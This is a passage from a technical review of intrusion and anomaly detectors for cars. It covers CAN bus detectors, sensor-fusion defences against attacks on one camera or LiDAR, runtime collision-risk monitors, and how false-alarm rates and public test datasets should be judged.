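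It is also unclear whether the table includes altered harmless traffic. Dang and colleagues write that they altered only attack windows when comparing the methods. But if half of the 190 windows were harmless and unaltered, the original network would have classified most of them correctly, and its accuracy could not have fallen to 1%. Either they also altered harmless windows, or the test set was not half harmless. If they did alter harmless windows, the experiment contains false-alarm results that the paper does not report separately.

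These false alarms would matter because the system warns the driver and also blocks messages it classifies as malicious, diverting them to storage before they reach the brake units. Dang and colleagues measured an average delay of 7.8 milliseconds, which fits within the 10 milliseconds between messages, but they did not measure how often the retrained system would divert genuine messages.

The altered attacks may be unrealistic too. Each window contains roughly 20,000 signal values, at most about 1,100 of them in the forged second. The modified DeepFool changed more than 6,500 values on average, so most of its changes fell on genuine data, either in other signals or at other times. An attacker would need to control far more of the traffic than the original forgery required. The 1% accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of the danger on a road, though still a useful sign of how sensitive the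 network is.

### Retraining on the Hyundai recordings

Zenden and colleagues measured false alarms on unaltered traffic after retraining. They retrained three of their four detectors on altered attacks from one part of the recordings and tested them on another part, with and without alterations. After retraining, the altered attacks had almost no effect on these detectors. The small neural network's false-alarm rate rose slightly, and the detector that combines five models by vote did slightly worse on unaltered data, most clearly in the fuzzing scenario and the scenario that allowed any change. They did not retrain the recurrent predictor, because the altered attacks had hardly affected it.

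Zenden and colleagues show the increase in the false-alarm rate only in a plot and call it small. But on a bus with 2,000 messages a second, a rise of 0.1 percentage points adds two false alarms every second. About half of their test data were attacks, so such an increase is easy to overlook in accuracy or F1. They themselves consider a false-alarm rate close to zero essential in cars, because nobody can handle incidents remotely and an automatic response could disable services for no reason.

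Zenden and colleagues did not alter any harmless messages, so the false-alarm rate on altered harmless traffic is unknown both before and after retraining. They also did not adapt the attack to the retrained detectors, which they leave to future work. All the altered messages, including those in the final test, came from the original small network. The near-complete recovery therefore applies only to an adversary who keeps using changes designed for the original detector after it has been replaced.

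## Experiments that disturb one sensor among several

Self-driving cars usually combine several kinds of sensor, such as cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. In experiments, networks that merge the sensors' data did not use the healthy sensors to make up for a faulty or attacked one unless researchers trained them to, even though the sensors observe the same scene. Comparing the sensors' readings can reveal an attack, but readings from healthy sensors also often differ, so a strict comparison causes many false alarms.

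### One altered source can outweigh two clean ones

Yang and colleagues tested object detection on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. Their networks detected cars using a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. The researchers altered only one of these inputs at a time. Each value in that input could change by at most 16 on a scale of 256, in whichever direction harmed detection most.

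The table gives the average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a network finds most cars and reports few that are not there.

| Network | Nothing altered | Camera image altered | LiDAR depth altered | Two-camera depth altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins features from all sources | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averages one network per source | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Learns a weight for each source | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
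| Finds the odd one out | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Receives only the two clean sources | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Averaging fails because one altered source can dominate the average, just as one shifted channel can dominate a summed anomaly score. If two clean sources each give "car" a score of 2 and the altered source gives it −10, the average is −2 and the network misses the car.

The bottom row shows that the two clean sources contained enough information. A network trained on them without the LiDAR map scored 93.2, almost as high as the best network with all three.

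### Training a network to find the odd one out

Yang and colleagues' remedy is the "odd one out" network in the table. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on clean data and froze the parts that turn each source into features.
2. They added a network that compares the three sets of features. It outputs four probabilities, one for each source being the altered one and one for all three being clean.
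3. They added four ways of merging the features. Three of them each leave out one source, and the fourth uses everything.
4. In each round of training, they altered each source in turn to do the most damage to the current network. They then adjusted only the new parts, to improve both the guess about the altered source and the detection of objects.

The merged result is a weighted average,

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i\, e_i$$

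where $e_i$ is the output of one way of merging and $o_i$ is the matching probability from the comparison network. If that network is confident that the LiDAR map is altered, nearly all the weight goes to the version without LiDAR.

Yang and colleagues computed the final test attacks against the finished defence, as a fair test requires. The defence lowered the score for cars on clean data from 93.5 to 90.6, although they describe clean performance as not degraded.

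The comparison network recognised clean KITTI data as clean 96.2% of the time. If its output triggered an alarm and this rate held for whole frames, 3.8% of clean frames would cause false alarms, or about 23 a minute at ten frames a second. The network judges each part of the image separately, so the rate per frame could differ. The same mistake does much less harm when the output only affects how the sources are merged, because the car loses one healthy source but still has two others that show nearly the same thing.

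The method depends on the sources sharing information. On kitchen videos, where the sources were images, motion and sound, the comparison network classified only 66.8% of clean inputs as clean. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to these sources sharing less information.

The experiments also tested attacks on only one source at a time. On a real car, a light aimed at one camera could disturb both the camera image and the depth map computed from the camera pair, leaving only the LiDAR map clean. The network is also not lightweight, since its KITTI version has about 208 million parameters.

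### Checking a LiDAR against two cameras

A consistency check between the sensors can work without changes to the driving network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed one in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* to detect bright light aimed at a camera and false laser pulses sent to a LiDAR. They simulated both attacks on KITTI recordings.

The check compares two estimates of distance. The LiDAR measures distance directly, while the cameras give it indirectly, because an object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in their two images. This difference in pixels is the disparity $d$, and the distance is

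$$z = \frac{f b}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the distance between the cameras. For each frame, the check works as follows:

1. A neural network computes the disparity at every pixel of one camera's image.
2. The program converts each LiDAR distance into a disparity and assigns it to the matching pixel.
3. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two disparities differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the smaller one.
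4. The check raises an alarm if the share of inconsistent pixels passes a threshold. Pixels without a LiDAR reading do not count.

Less than 20% of the pixels were inconsistent in most harmless frames, compared with more than 25% in most attacked frames. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless frames exceeded it, the check caught 99.89% of attacked frames, averaged over every combination of attacked sensors. A version that compared detected objects instead of pixels caught only 60% to 65%.

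The 1% false-alarm rate was chosen, not measured on new drives. At ten frames a second, it would mean six false alarms a minute. Zhang and colleagues also tried a threshold that no harmless frame exceeded, and the check still caught 99.46% of attacks. But if they set that threshold at the largest error in their 1,000 recorded frames, a new frame from similar driving would have about a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding it, or one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Fog or a misaligned camera could raise that rate.

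The three-pixel rule makes the check much less sensitive at long range. Suppose $f$ is 700 pixels and the cameras are half a metre apart. If the LiDAR places an object at 10 metres, the pixel counts as inconsistent if the cameras place the object nearer than 9.2 metres or farther than 10.9. If the LiDAR places the object at 50 metres, the cameras can place it anywhere from 35 to 87.5 metres without the pixel counting as inconsistent.

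The alarm can also miss small disturbances, because it depends on the share of inconsistent pixels in the whole view. The detection rate passed 90% when glare covered about 24% of the image, but was low when glare covered 5% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a standard vehicle detector still worked well at those lower levels. However, that detector's score is an average over many scenes, and a small spot of glare could hide the only pedestrian in the road.

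### Identifying the attacked sensor

With one LiDAR and two cameras, an attack on any sensor raises the same alarm, so the check cannot identify which sensor is wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with one LiDAR and $n$ cameras, their method can identify up to $n-2$ attacked sensors if every individual check is correct.

The method chooses one camera as a reference and checks it together with every pair of the other sensors. For a LiDAR (L), two cameras (A and B) and a reference camera (R), the alarms form these patterns:

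| Attacked sensor | Check of L, A, R | Check of L, B, R | Check of A, B, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| L | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| A | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| B | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| R | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The same reasoning works for more cameras. If one check raises no alarm, its three sensors are healthy, and the method can test every other sensor alongside two of them. If all the checks raise alarms, the reference must be under attack. At most $n-2$ of the $n+1$ sensors are attacked, so at least three are healthy, and a healthy reference would have passed the check with two other healthy sensors. The method then drops the reference and starts again with another camera.

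In tests where one of four sensors was attacked, the method correctly identified that sensor 98.15% of the time when the false-alarm rate for each check was set to 1%. At 5%, this fell to 95.75%.

A single false alarm can make the method flag a healthy sensor as attacked. Suppose nobody is attacking the car, but the check of L, A and R raises an alarm by mistake. No row of the table has exactly one alarm, but the published algorithm still identifies either L or A as the attacked sensor, depending on which of the other two checks it uses for comparison. A designer could make the algorithm ignore single alarms, but it would then also ignore some real attacks that one of the checks had missed.

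### AD2, a detector for attacks on cameras

An attack that ruins object detection does not always make a car drive dangerously. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that an attack's effect on detection precision was decoupled from its effect on driving safety. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, explains that an error causes harm only if it persists after the car combines its sensor data and carries out later steps such as tracking and planning. For example, faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern LiDAR is difficult, but a moving fake object farther away may lead the car to predict a collision and brake hard.

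In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested complete driving systems in CARLA, a driving simulator. They disturbed the camera images and left the other sensors alone. The disturbances were blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser; small digital changes that create ghost objects; and coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame cut the score from 100 to 0.13 for the Transfuser system and from 74 to 1.5 for Interfuser. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36. The smaller effects are less reliable, because the scores appear to come from single runs on one 1,130-metre route. In several runs with stripes, Interfuser scored 100, higher than with no attack.

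Sahu and colleagues then built AD2 to detect these attacks. It takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, compares them across cameras and over time, and labels the newest images as harmless or as one of the three attacks. AD2 takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision on a workstation graphics card. Its 1.1 million parameters are few for an image detector, but about 180 times as many as in Khandelwal and Shreejith's network for CAN frames.

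The table compares AD2 with two versions of a statistical method for finding unusual images (CoP and CoRP), a measure of image sharpness (LAP4), and a larger neural network (CyberDet). The false-alarm and miss rates follow from the paper's rates for the "harmless" label.

| Detector | False alarms | Attacks missed | Blur labelled correctly | Ghost objects labelled correctly | Stripes labelled correctly |
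|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 99.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CoRP | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| LAP4 | 10.2% | 59% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet | 2.5% | 1.1% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CoP and CoRP miss no attacks only because they label almost every harmless image as an attack too. CyberDet is the only strong competitor, and its 2.5% false alarm rate would produce 30 false alarms a minute at the simulator's 20 frames a second.

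AD2's perfect score comes from 1,780 harmless samples on a single simulated route. Even if those samples were independent, they would only rule out false-alarm rates above about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute. The training route was different, but the simulator and the three kinds of attack were the same. AD2 may have learned what these disturbances look like rather than how images from healthy cameras normally match. If so, it might flag blur from a rough road as an attack. A test with harmless blur could check this.

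Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that such an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are hard to produce in practice. That argument does not apply to the ghost objects, which come from digital changes to the image.

### Healthy sensors disagree about many objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera and a LiDAR disagree when there is no attack. They ran one camera-only detector and one LiDAR-only detector and recorded which of them found each labelled object. Their database covers about 0.4 million objects from three driving datasets, and the figures below come from 187,544 objects in one of them, nuScenes. The last column leaves out objects that neither detector found, because a check in a car would have no record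 of them.

| Object | Both | Camera only | LiDAR only | Neither | Share of detected objects found by only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 52.1% | 5.3% | 19.6% | 23.0% | 32% |
| Truck | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% | 37% |
| Pedestrian | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% | 55% |
| Bicycle | 21.3% | 14.2% | 18.5% | 46.0% | 61% |
| Traffic cone | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% | 51% |
| All objects | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 45% |

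For 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, the camera found the object and the LiDAR detector missed it. A cone is small and returns few laser pulses, so the LiDAR detector misses cones more often than trucks. But for 24.2% of trucks, only the LiDAR detector found the object, so the two detectors disagreed on similar shares of cones (31%) and trucks (27%).

A check that treated any disagreement between detectors as an attack would raise an alarm on almost every frame in these data, because the average frame contains about 31 labelled objects and about ten of them are found by only one detector. Ignoring distant objects would not solve the problem, because the detectors disagree on 24% of objects even within 10 metres.

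The designer could allow a certain number of disagreements per frame. In an invented frame with 31 objects, each object has an independent 31% chance of being detected by only one sensor. An alarm set at 19 or more disagreements would go off in about 0.05% of harmless frames. If an attacker then adds one ghost car that only the LiDAR detects, the alarm rate rises to about 0.16%, so the check would miss the ghost car in more than 99.8% of frames.

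A detector would do better to judge each disagreement between sensors by the type of object and its distance. A truck that only the camera detects is unusual and deserves more suspicion than a cone would in the same case. Cao and colleagues derived rules of this kind, such as trusting the camera when a cone or pedestrian returns fewer than five laser points. They used the patterns to improve how sensor data is merged and did not test them on attacks. An attacker who knew the rules could fake the kinds of object on which the sensors often disagree.

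The exact percentages depend on the two detectors. With a weaker camera detector, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. The figures count only missed objects, so false detections would add further disagreements. Zhang and colleagues' check avoids part of the problem because it compares distances, so neither sensor has to recognise a cone. It still has to tolerate disagreement on up to about 20% of pixels, which they found in most harmless frames.

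### Setting the threshold on harmless disturbances

Instead of setting a threshold on clean data, testers could set it on data with harmless disturbances.

Suppose a check compares two speed readings. On clean data, their difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h. During a harmless disturbance, such as slight wheel slip, the standard deviation rises to 2 km/h. The table compares a threshold that gives a 0.1% false alarm rate on clean data with one that gives a 5% rate during the disturbance. The attack shifts one reading, with no other disturbance present.

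| Threshold set on | Largest difference allowed | False alarms, clean | False alarms, disturbed | 3 km/h attack caught | 6 km/h attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.6 km/h | 0.1% | 41% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| Disturbed data | 3.9 km/h | Almost 0% | 5% | 3% | Almost 100% |

The higher threshold removes most of the false alarms and still catches the large attack, but almost always misses the small one. It is a good choice only if an error of 3 km/h does no harm.

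In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Li and Xu (2026) set thresholds this way for robot arms, not cars. Their check uses the arm's joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compares this with where the control network's visual features place it. They added patches of random noise to clean training images and chose a threshold that kept false alarms on these images below 5%.

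On clean test images, mostly from a simulator, the check's false-alarm rate averaged 1.7% for one control network and 0.9% for another. It caught 97.8% of attacked images for the first network and 93.8% for the second. The 5% limit applies only to noise patches, and other harmless changes can have a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues rotated the camera by 5 degrees, the anomaly score separated the rotated views from normal ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95, so a knocked camera could set off the attack alarm.

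For a car, testers could apply the method to the LiDAR and camera check by setting the check's threshold using drives with rain, low sun, dirty lenses and slightly misaligned cameras. They would then need to count false alarms on separate drives with the same disturbances, and repeat the attacks to see how large a fake object or patch of glare goes undetected at the new threshold.

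## Tests of runtime monitors, counted in driving time

At ten frames a second, six wrongly flagged frames in a minute could be six separate false alarms or one lasting about half a second, and the rate per frame is the same either way. One odd situation usually produces a run of flagged frames, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Drivers care how many separate alarms they get per minute or hour, and whether a real warning comes early enough to act on. The monitors in this section look for unsafe driving or unreliable perception, whatever the cause, not for attacks.

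### What 1% of frames means for a whole run

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor for Baidu's driving system Apollo in the CARLA simulator. The monitor reads a quarter of a second of messages between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. Each decision takes 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Cheng and colleagues chose thresholds that should flag 1% or 5% of safe frames, then used the same thresholds on new runs.

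The table shows the results after the monitor's initial training. The rates on safe frames and the counts of runs are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Scenario | Target rate | Actual rate on safe frames | Unsafe frames caught | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1% | 1.9% | 25% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Highway | 5% | 7.0% | 49% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
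| Intersection | 1% | 0.7% | 25% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| Intersection | 5% | 4.8% | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |

The false-alarm target was 1%, but 60% of the safe highway runs had a false alarm, and the runs lasted only 22 seconds on average. That is at least 30 false alarms in 27 minutes of driving. This is partly because the threshold produced almost twice as many false alarms on the new highway runs as intended.

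Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm reduced the number of safe highway runs with a false alarm from 30 to 19, but it also reduced the number of collision runs caught from 21 to 16. This rule would help far more if the errors were independent from frame to frame.

Counting by run can also overstate a monitor's performance, because any flagged frame in a collision run counts as a detection, however early it comes. Cheng and colleagues found that a rule-based safety check counted as detecting 3 of the 25 highway collisions, even though its alarms in those runs all fell on safe frames.

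With the 5% target, the median first warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the intersection. A car braking at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and 4.6 seconds from 100 km/h. But the study labels only the last three seconds before a collision as unsafe, so at least half of the first highway warnings count as false alarms. Some may have been early signs of danger, but others were probably luck, since the monitor flagged 7% of safe frames.

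### Collision-risk monitors on recorded drives

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts false alarms as events. It tests two monitors for an end-to-end planner, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The better monitor uses the planner's internal description of the plan and of each nearby road user, along with the predicted distances between them, and leaves the planner unchanged.

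The tests ran the monitors with four planners on 50 minutes of nuScenes recordings, made up of 150 scenes of 20 seconds with two labelled frames a second. The planners only proposed paths for drives that had already taken place, so no real crashes occurred. A plan counts as a collision if, within three seconds, it comes within a metre of another road user's recorded position. This definition is broad, and each planner entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds.

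An alarm event is an unbroken run of flagged frames. It is false if no collision frame occurs during the run or in the three seconds after it. A collision episode is an unbroken run of collision frames. The monitor catches an episode if it raises an alarm at any point from three seconds before the episode starts until it ends, so an alarm at the very end counts as much as an early one.

The table gives the share of episodes that the better monitor caught. The figures in brackets are for a simple rule that checks whether the planner's forecast of other road users overlaps its plan.

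| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | One every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7% (38.7%) | 68.8% (67.7%) | 83.9% (75.1%) |
| VAD | 33.6% (31.3%) | 45.5% (45.5%) | 70.9% (48.1%) |
| GenAD | 47.8% (42.6%) | 68.7% (60.0%) | 77.4% (67.2%) |
| SparseDrive | 54.0% (44.2%) | 58.4% (66.4%) | 73.4% (70.0%) |

At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor missed about half or more of the episodes. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 70.9% to 83.9% of them. It beat the simple rule by a statistically significant margin in only four of the twelve comparisons. Xiong and colleagues set the thresholds on the same 50 minutes they used for scoring, so the false-alarm rates could be higher on new drives, as they were on the highway in Cheng and colleagues' work.

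Dangerous plans were so common in this test that collision episodes and false alarms occurred at broadly similar rates. If a collision episode happened only once in 100 hours of driving, a monitor that raised one false alarm every two minutes would raise 3,000 for each episode. If it caught half the episodes, it would raise 6,000 false alarms for each correct warning.

Counting events can understate false alarms, because an alarm that never stops counts as one event. A monitor that flagged every frame in these recordings would have at most one false alarm per scene, or three a minute. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by lowering the threshold only until the count first reaches the limit. Reporting the share of driving time spent in alarm would also reveal such constant alarms.

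### How many hours a rare false alarm takes to measure

A useful monitor might raise one false alarm an hour, and Xiong and colleagues point out that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure such a rate. If false alarms come independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A monitor with one false alarm an hour would therefore raise none in 50 minutes 43% of the time, and one with three an hour would raise none 8% of the time.

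Even a good monitor would usually fail the minimum test for a rate below one an hour, which is three hours without a false alarm. A longer test can allow a few false alarms and still support the claim with the same 95% confidence:

| False alarms allowed | Hours of driving needed | Chance that a monitor with one false alarm every two hours passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% |
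| 5 | 10.5 | 57% |
| 12 | 19.4 | 82% |

A fair test of a monitor that is twice as good as claimed therefore takes about 20 hours of driving, more than 20 times the length of the nuScenes validation set. Estimating a rate of one false alarm an hour to within 20% would take about 100 hours. For a claim of one false alarm per 1,000 hours, every figure in the middle column would be 1,000 times as large.

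These are lower limits, because real false alarms cluster. Twenty hours on one dry motorway say little about rain or city streets.

### Letting the alarm brake the car

Ordinary driving contains too few collisions to measure misses, so testers have to create dangerous situations. Xiong and colleagues did this in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images from recorded scenes, and had the car brake to a standstill at the monitor's first alarm. Over 1,000 runs with the UniAD planner, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. It fell from 36.6% to 0.6% for stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% for oncoming traffic.

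In the experiment, the warnings often came in time to help. The experiment cannot measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily, because every scenario is dangerous. On the simulated data used to set the thresholds, the monitor flagged between 6% and 20% of the safe planning steps, which would be far too many for automatic braking on an ordinary road. Xiong and colleagues present the braking as a proof of concept.

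### Separate baselines for easy and difficult traffic

A monitor can also track how well the driving system forecasts the movements of other road users. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that forecast errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the recordings and the forecasting model.

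Errors tend to be small on a steady motorway and large at a busy junction. A monitor with a single baseline loose enough to tolerate the junction's errors reacts late when something goes wrong on the motorway. Tightening the baseline for the motorway causes false alarms at junctions.

Guo and Su's monitor estimates which group each new error belongs to, then applies that group's baseline, cumulative sum and threshold. The table gives the average detection delay in simulated sequences, with both monitors calibrated to the same false-alarm level.

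| Switching between easy and difficult traffic | Single baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 steps | 11.8 steps |
| Random at every step | 13.8 steps | 12.9 steps |
| Each mode tends to persist | 18.7 steps | 11.2 steps |
| No fixed pattern | 17.2 steps | 12.0 steps |

Separate baselines cut the delay by 40% when each mode tended to persist, but by only 4% when the traffic never switched. For random switching, the paper reports a 14.6% reduction, but the delays it lists imply 6.5%. With persistent modes, false alarms came about 2,200 steps apart with separate baselines and 1,200 steps apart with a single baseline, so the comparison may understate the benefit of separate baselines.

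At two steps a second, as in the nuScenes recordings, the new monitor would raise a false alarm about every 19 minutes and detect a problem after 5.6 seconds instead of 9.4. Detection after 5.6 seconds is still late for avoiding a collision, but it could be soon enough for the car to start driving more cautiously.

These results assume that the monitor already has a description of the errors the problem will cause. Without one, it can choose the wrong baseline, because it must choose from the error alone. Suppose normal errors average 0.5 metres in easy traffic and 2 metres in difficult traffic, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres. A fault that doubles the error in easy traffic to 1 metre puts it five standard deviations above the easy baseline but only two below the difficult one, so the monitor may classify it as ordinary difficult traffic.

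### Safety gained and availability lost

A car that hands control back to the driver at every alarm is less useful if many alarms are false. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, measure this for a monitor that uses readable rules about weather, time of day and image quality to predict when an object detector will miss something. They use three measures:

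- Safety gain is the share of all images in which the detector fails and the monitor raises an alarm.
- Residual hazard is the share in which the detector fails and the monitor stays silent.
- Availability cost is the share in which the detector works and the monitor raises an alarm anyway.

The monitor's rules are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can partly match a rule. The table compares this monitor with others on hazardous failures, in which the detector misses a car in the region ahead.

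| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Random alarms | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |

Salvi and colleagues' monitor caught none of the hazardous failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same safety gain with no loss of availability. They nevertheless conclude that their monitor protects the car without much loss of availability. They attribute the low safety gain to the detector's reliability in the conditions they allowed. That is plausible for hazardous failures, which occurred in only about 11 of some 2,300 images, but it does not explain the results for all missed objects, where the detector failed on about 41% of images and the monitor caught failures in fewer than 2%.

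The table's figures are also inconsistent. For monitors tested on the same images, safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total, the share of images with a hazardous failure. Here the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

An availability cost of 3.2% corresponds to about two minutes per hour of driving. Losing the system for two minutes at once is very different from losing it for a fraction of a second a thousand times, but a test on separate images cannot distinguish the two.

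### What carries over to attack detectors

A monitor for unsafe driving can catch a new kind of attack if the attack makes the car drive dangerously. It would not react to a forged coolant reading that left the driving unchanged. An attack that hides an object from the planner may also hide it from the monitor. Xiong and colleagues tested monitors with the planner UniAD. At a threshold that flagged 10% of safe frames, the better monitor caught 79% of collisions with objects the planner had detected, but only 17.5% of collisions with objects the planner had missed. There was no such gap for two of the other planners.

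Guo and Su's results are closer to a test against attacks, because they used an adversarial method to alter the recorded movements of other road users within physical limits. On highway recordings, these changes raised the average forecast error by 27% to 30%. But they used the method to fool the forecasting model, not the monitor. An adversary who knew about the monitor could try to keep the errors within the range that difficult traffic causes.

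A detector can also correctly detect its target event and still raise false alarms about danger. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied a driving model that states its next manoeuvre in words, and checked whether the model's planned path matched the statement. Among 100 cases with a sound statement, 26 paths did not match, but only 7 of those were unsafe. A perfect mismatch detector would raise 19 alarms over safe paths and miss the two unsafe paths that matched. An attack detector linked to the brakes has the same problem if most of the attacks it finds are harmless.

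The counting method is the part of these tests that applies most directly to CAN bus detectors. The extra-trees detector's four false alarms a second are flagged frames, and Hossain and Moriano do not report how many separate events they form. If a few stuck signals cause most of them, the driver would be interrupted far less often than the frame count suggests. Showing that false alarms are rare also takes as many hours of driving for a CAN detector as for a runtime monitor, even though the CAN test data contain many more frames. Twenty hours on a busy bus produce 144 million frames, but millions of near-identical frames from one short drive would not substitute for those hours.

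## What test data and vehicle trials say about clean accuracy

Many CAN detectors score above 99% on unaltered test data, partly because the tests are easy. Most public recordings come from a single car, many of the attacks in them differ sharply from normal traffic, and some ways of dividing a recording put near copies of the test messages into the training data. In a trial on a moving car, detection rates were close to 100%, but the false-alarm rates amounted to more than ten alarms a minute.

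### Where the recordings come from

Researchers without a test car depend on public datasets. The table describes four of them. The last, CAN-MIRGU, comes from Rajapaksha's 2024 doctoral thesis at Robert Gordon University, *Protecting vehicles from cyberattacks*.

| Dataset | Vehicles | Amount of data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Hacking | 1 | 16.6 million frames, about 2.3 hours on a busy bus | Flooding, fuzzing, two forged displays |
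| ROAD | 1 | Over 3.5 hours | Fuzzing and forged signals, some of them stealthy |
| can-train-and-test | 4 | Roughly ten times as much as Car Hacking | Nine kinds, the same on every vehicle |
| CAN-MIRGU | 1 | 17 hours without attacks, 3 hours with them | 36, of which 26 took place on the moving car |

The attacks in the Car Hacking dataset were injected into a real car's traffic through its diagnostic port, and every frame is labelled as normal or injected. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (2020), which introduced ROAD, criticised the public datasets of the time for containing only simple injected messages and simulated attacks. ROAD's attacks are more varied, but Rajapaksha points out that none took place while the car was driving on a road.

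Lampe and Meng (2023), in *can-train-and-test*, describe other problems with earlier datasets, such as too little attack-free traffic, too few vehicles, missing labels, and recordings from simulations or parked cars. They carried out many of their own attacks during live drives. Kidmose (2023), who published the recordings under the same title, lists the vehicles as a 2017 Subaru Forester, a 2016 Chevrolet Silverado, a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse and a 2011 Chevrolet Impala.

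For CAN-MIRGU, drivers drove a fully electric car on British public roads over six weeks in May and June 2023. Live attacks followed in October on a private proving ground, at no more than 30 mph. Rajapaksha made the other ten attacks afterwards by editing recordings. Five of these imitate a control unit that has stopped transmitting. They contain no forged frame to label, so the whole period counts as an attack, and an alarm at any point in it counts as correct.

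### Attacks that a simple rule can catch

In the Car Hacking recordings, forged messages arrive about every 0.6 milliseconds on average, or nearly 1,700 a second. That is almost as many messages as a busy CAN bus normally carries, so a program that only counted messages would detect the attack.

Fuzzing with random identifiers is also easy to catch. The standard format allows 2,048 identifiers, and the CAN-MIRGU car uses 56 of them. If an attacker picks identifiers at random from the full range, only 2.7% of the forged messages will have one that the car uses. A list of the 56 valid identifiers would catch about 97% of the forged messages, with no machine learning and no false alarms on normal traffic from that car.

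Detectors seem to learn rules of this kind. *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trained decision trees on common datasets, because a person can read the rules in a tree. The trees tended to rely on statistical quirks of the dataset rather than meaningful features of the attack. The analysis is preliminary and covers only detectors that classify one frame at a time as normal or malicious.

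Researchers long neglected masquerade attacks, which are harder to detect than injection attacks. In an injection attack, the attacker adds forged messages while the genuine sender keeps transmitting. In a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the genuine sender and then imitates it, so the number and timing of messages hardly change. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) cites a review of 42 approaches in which 86% dealt with injection attacks and only 7% with masquerade attacks. More recent work does cover masquerade attacks.

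Rajapaksha turned some injection attacks into masquerade attacks by deleting the genuine messages from the recordings, then tested three detectors on both versions. One checks the timing of messages, one is trained on the usual order of identifiers, and one is an autoencoder that analyzes payloads. The table gives the share of attacked 25-millisecond windows that each detector caught, first for injection and then for masquerade.

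| Forged message | Timing | Identifier order | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 100% → 0.9% | 100% → 71% | 98.6% → 99.9% |
| Brake warning | 100% → 13% | 100% → 100% | 93% → 99.9% |
| Speedometer at minimum | 100% → 14% | 100% → 99% | 100% → 99% |
| Wiper warning | 34% → 17% | 86% → 90% | 93% → 99% |

The timing detector scored perfectly on the injected steering attack only because of the extra messages. Without them, it flagged 0.9% of the attacked windows, a lower rate than the 11% of harmless windows it flagged in the same recording. The payload detector still performed well without the extra messages, although Rajapaksha warns that real masquerade attacks may differ from edited recordings.

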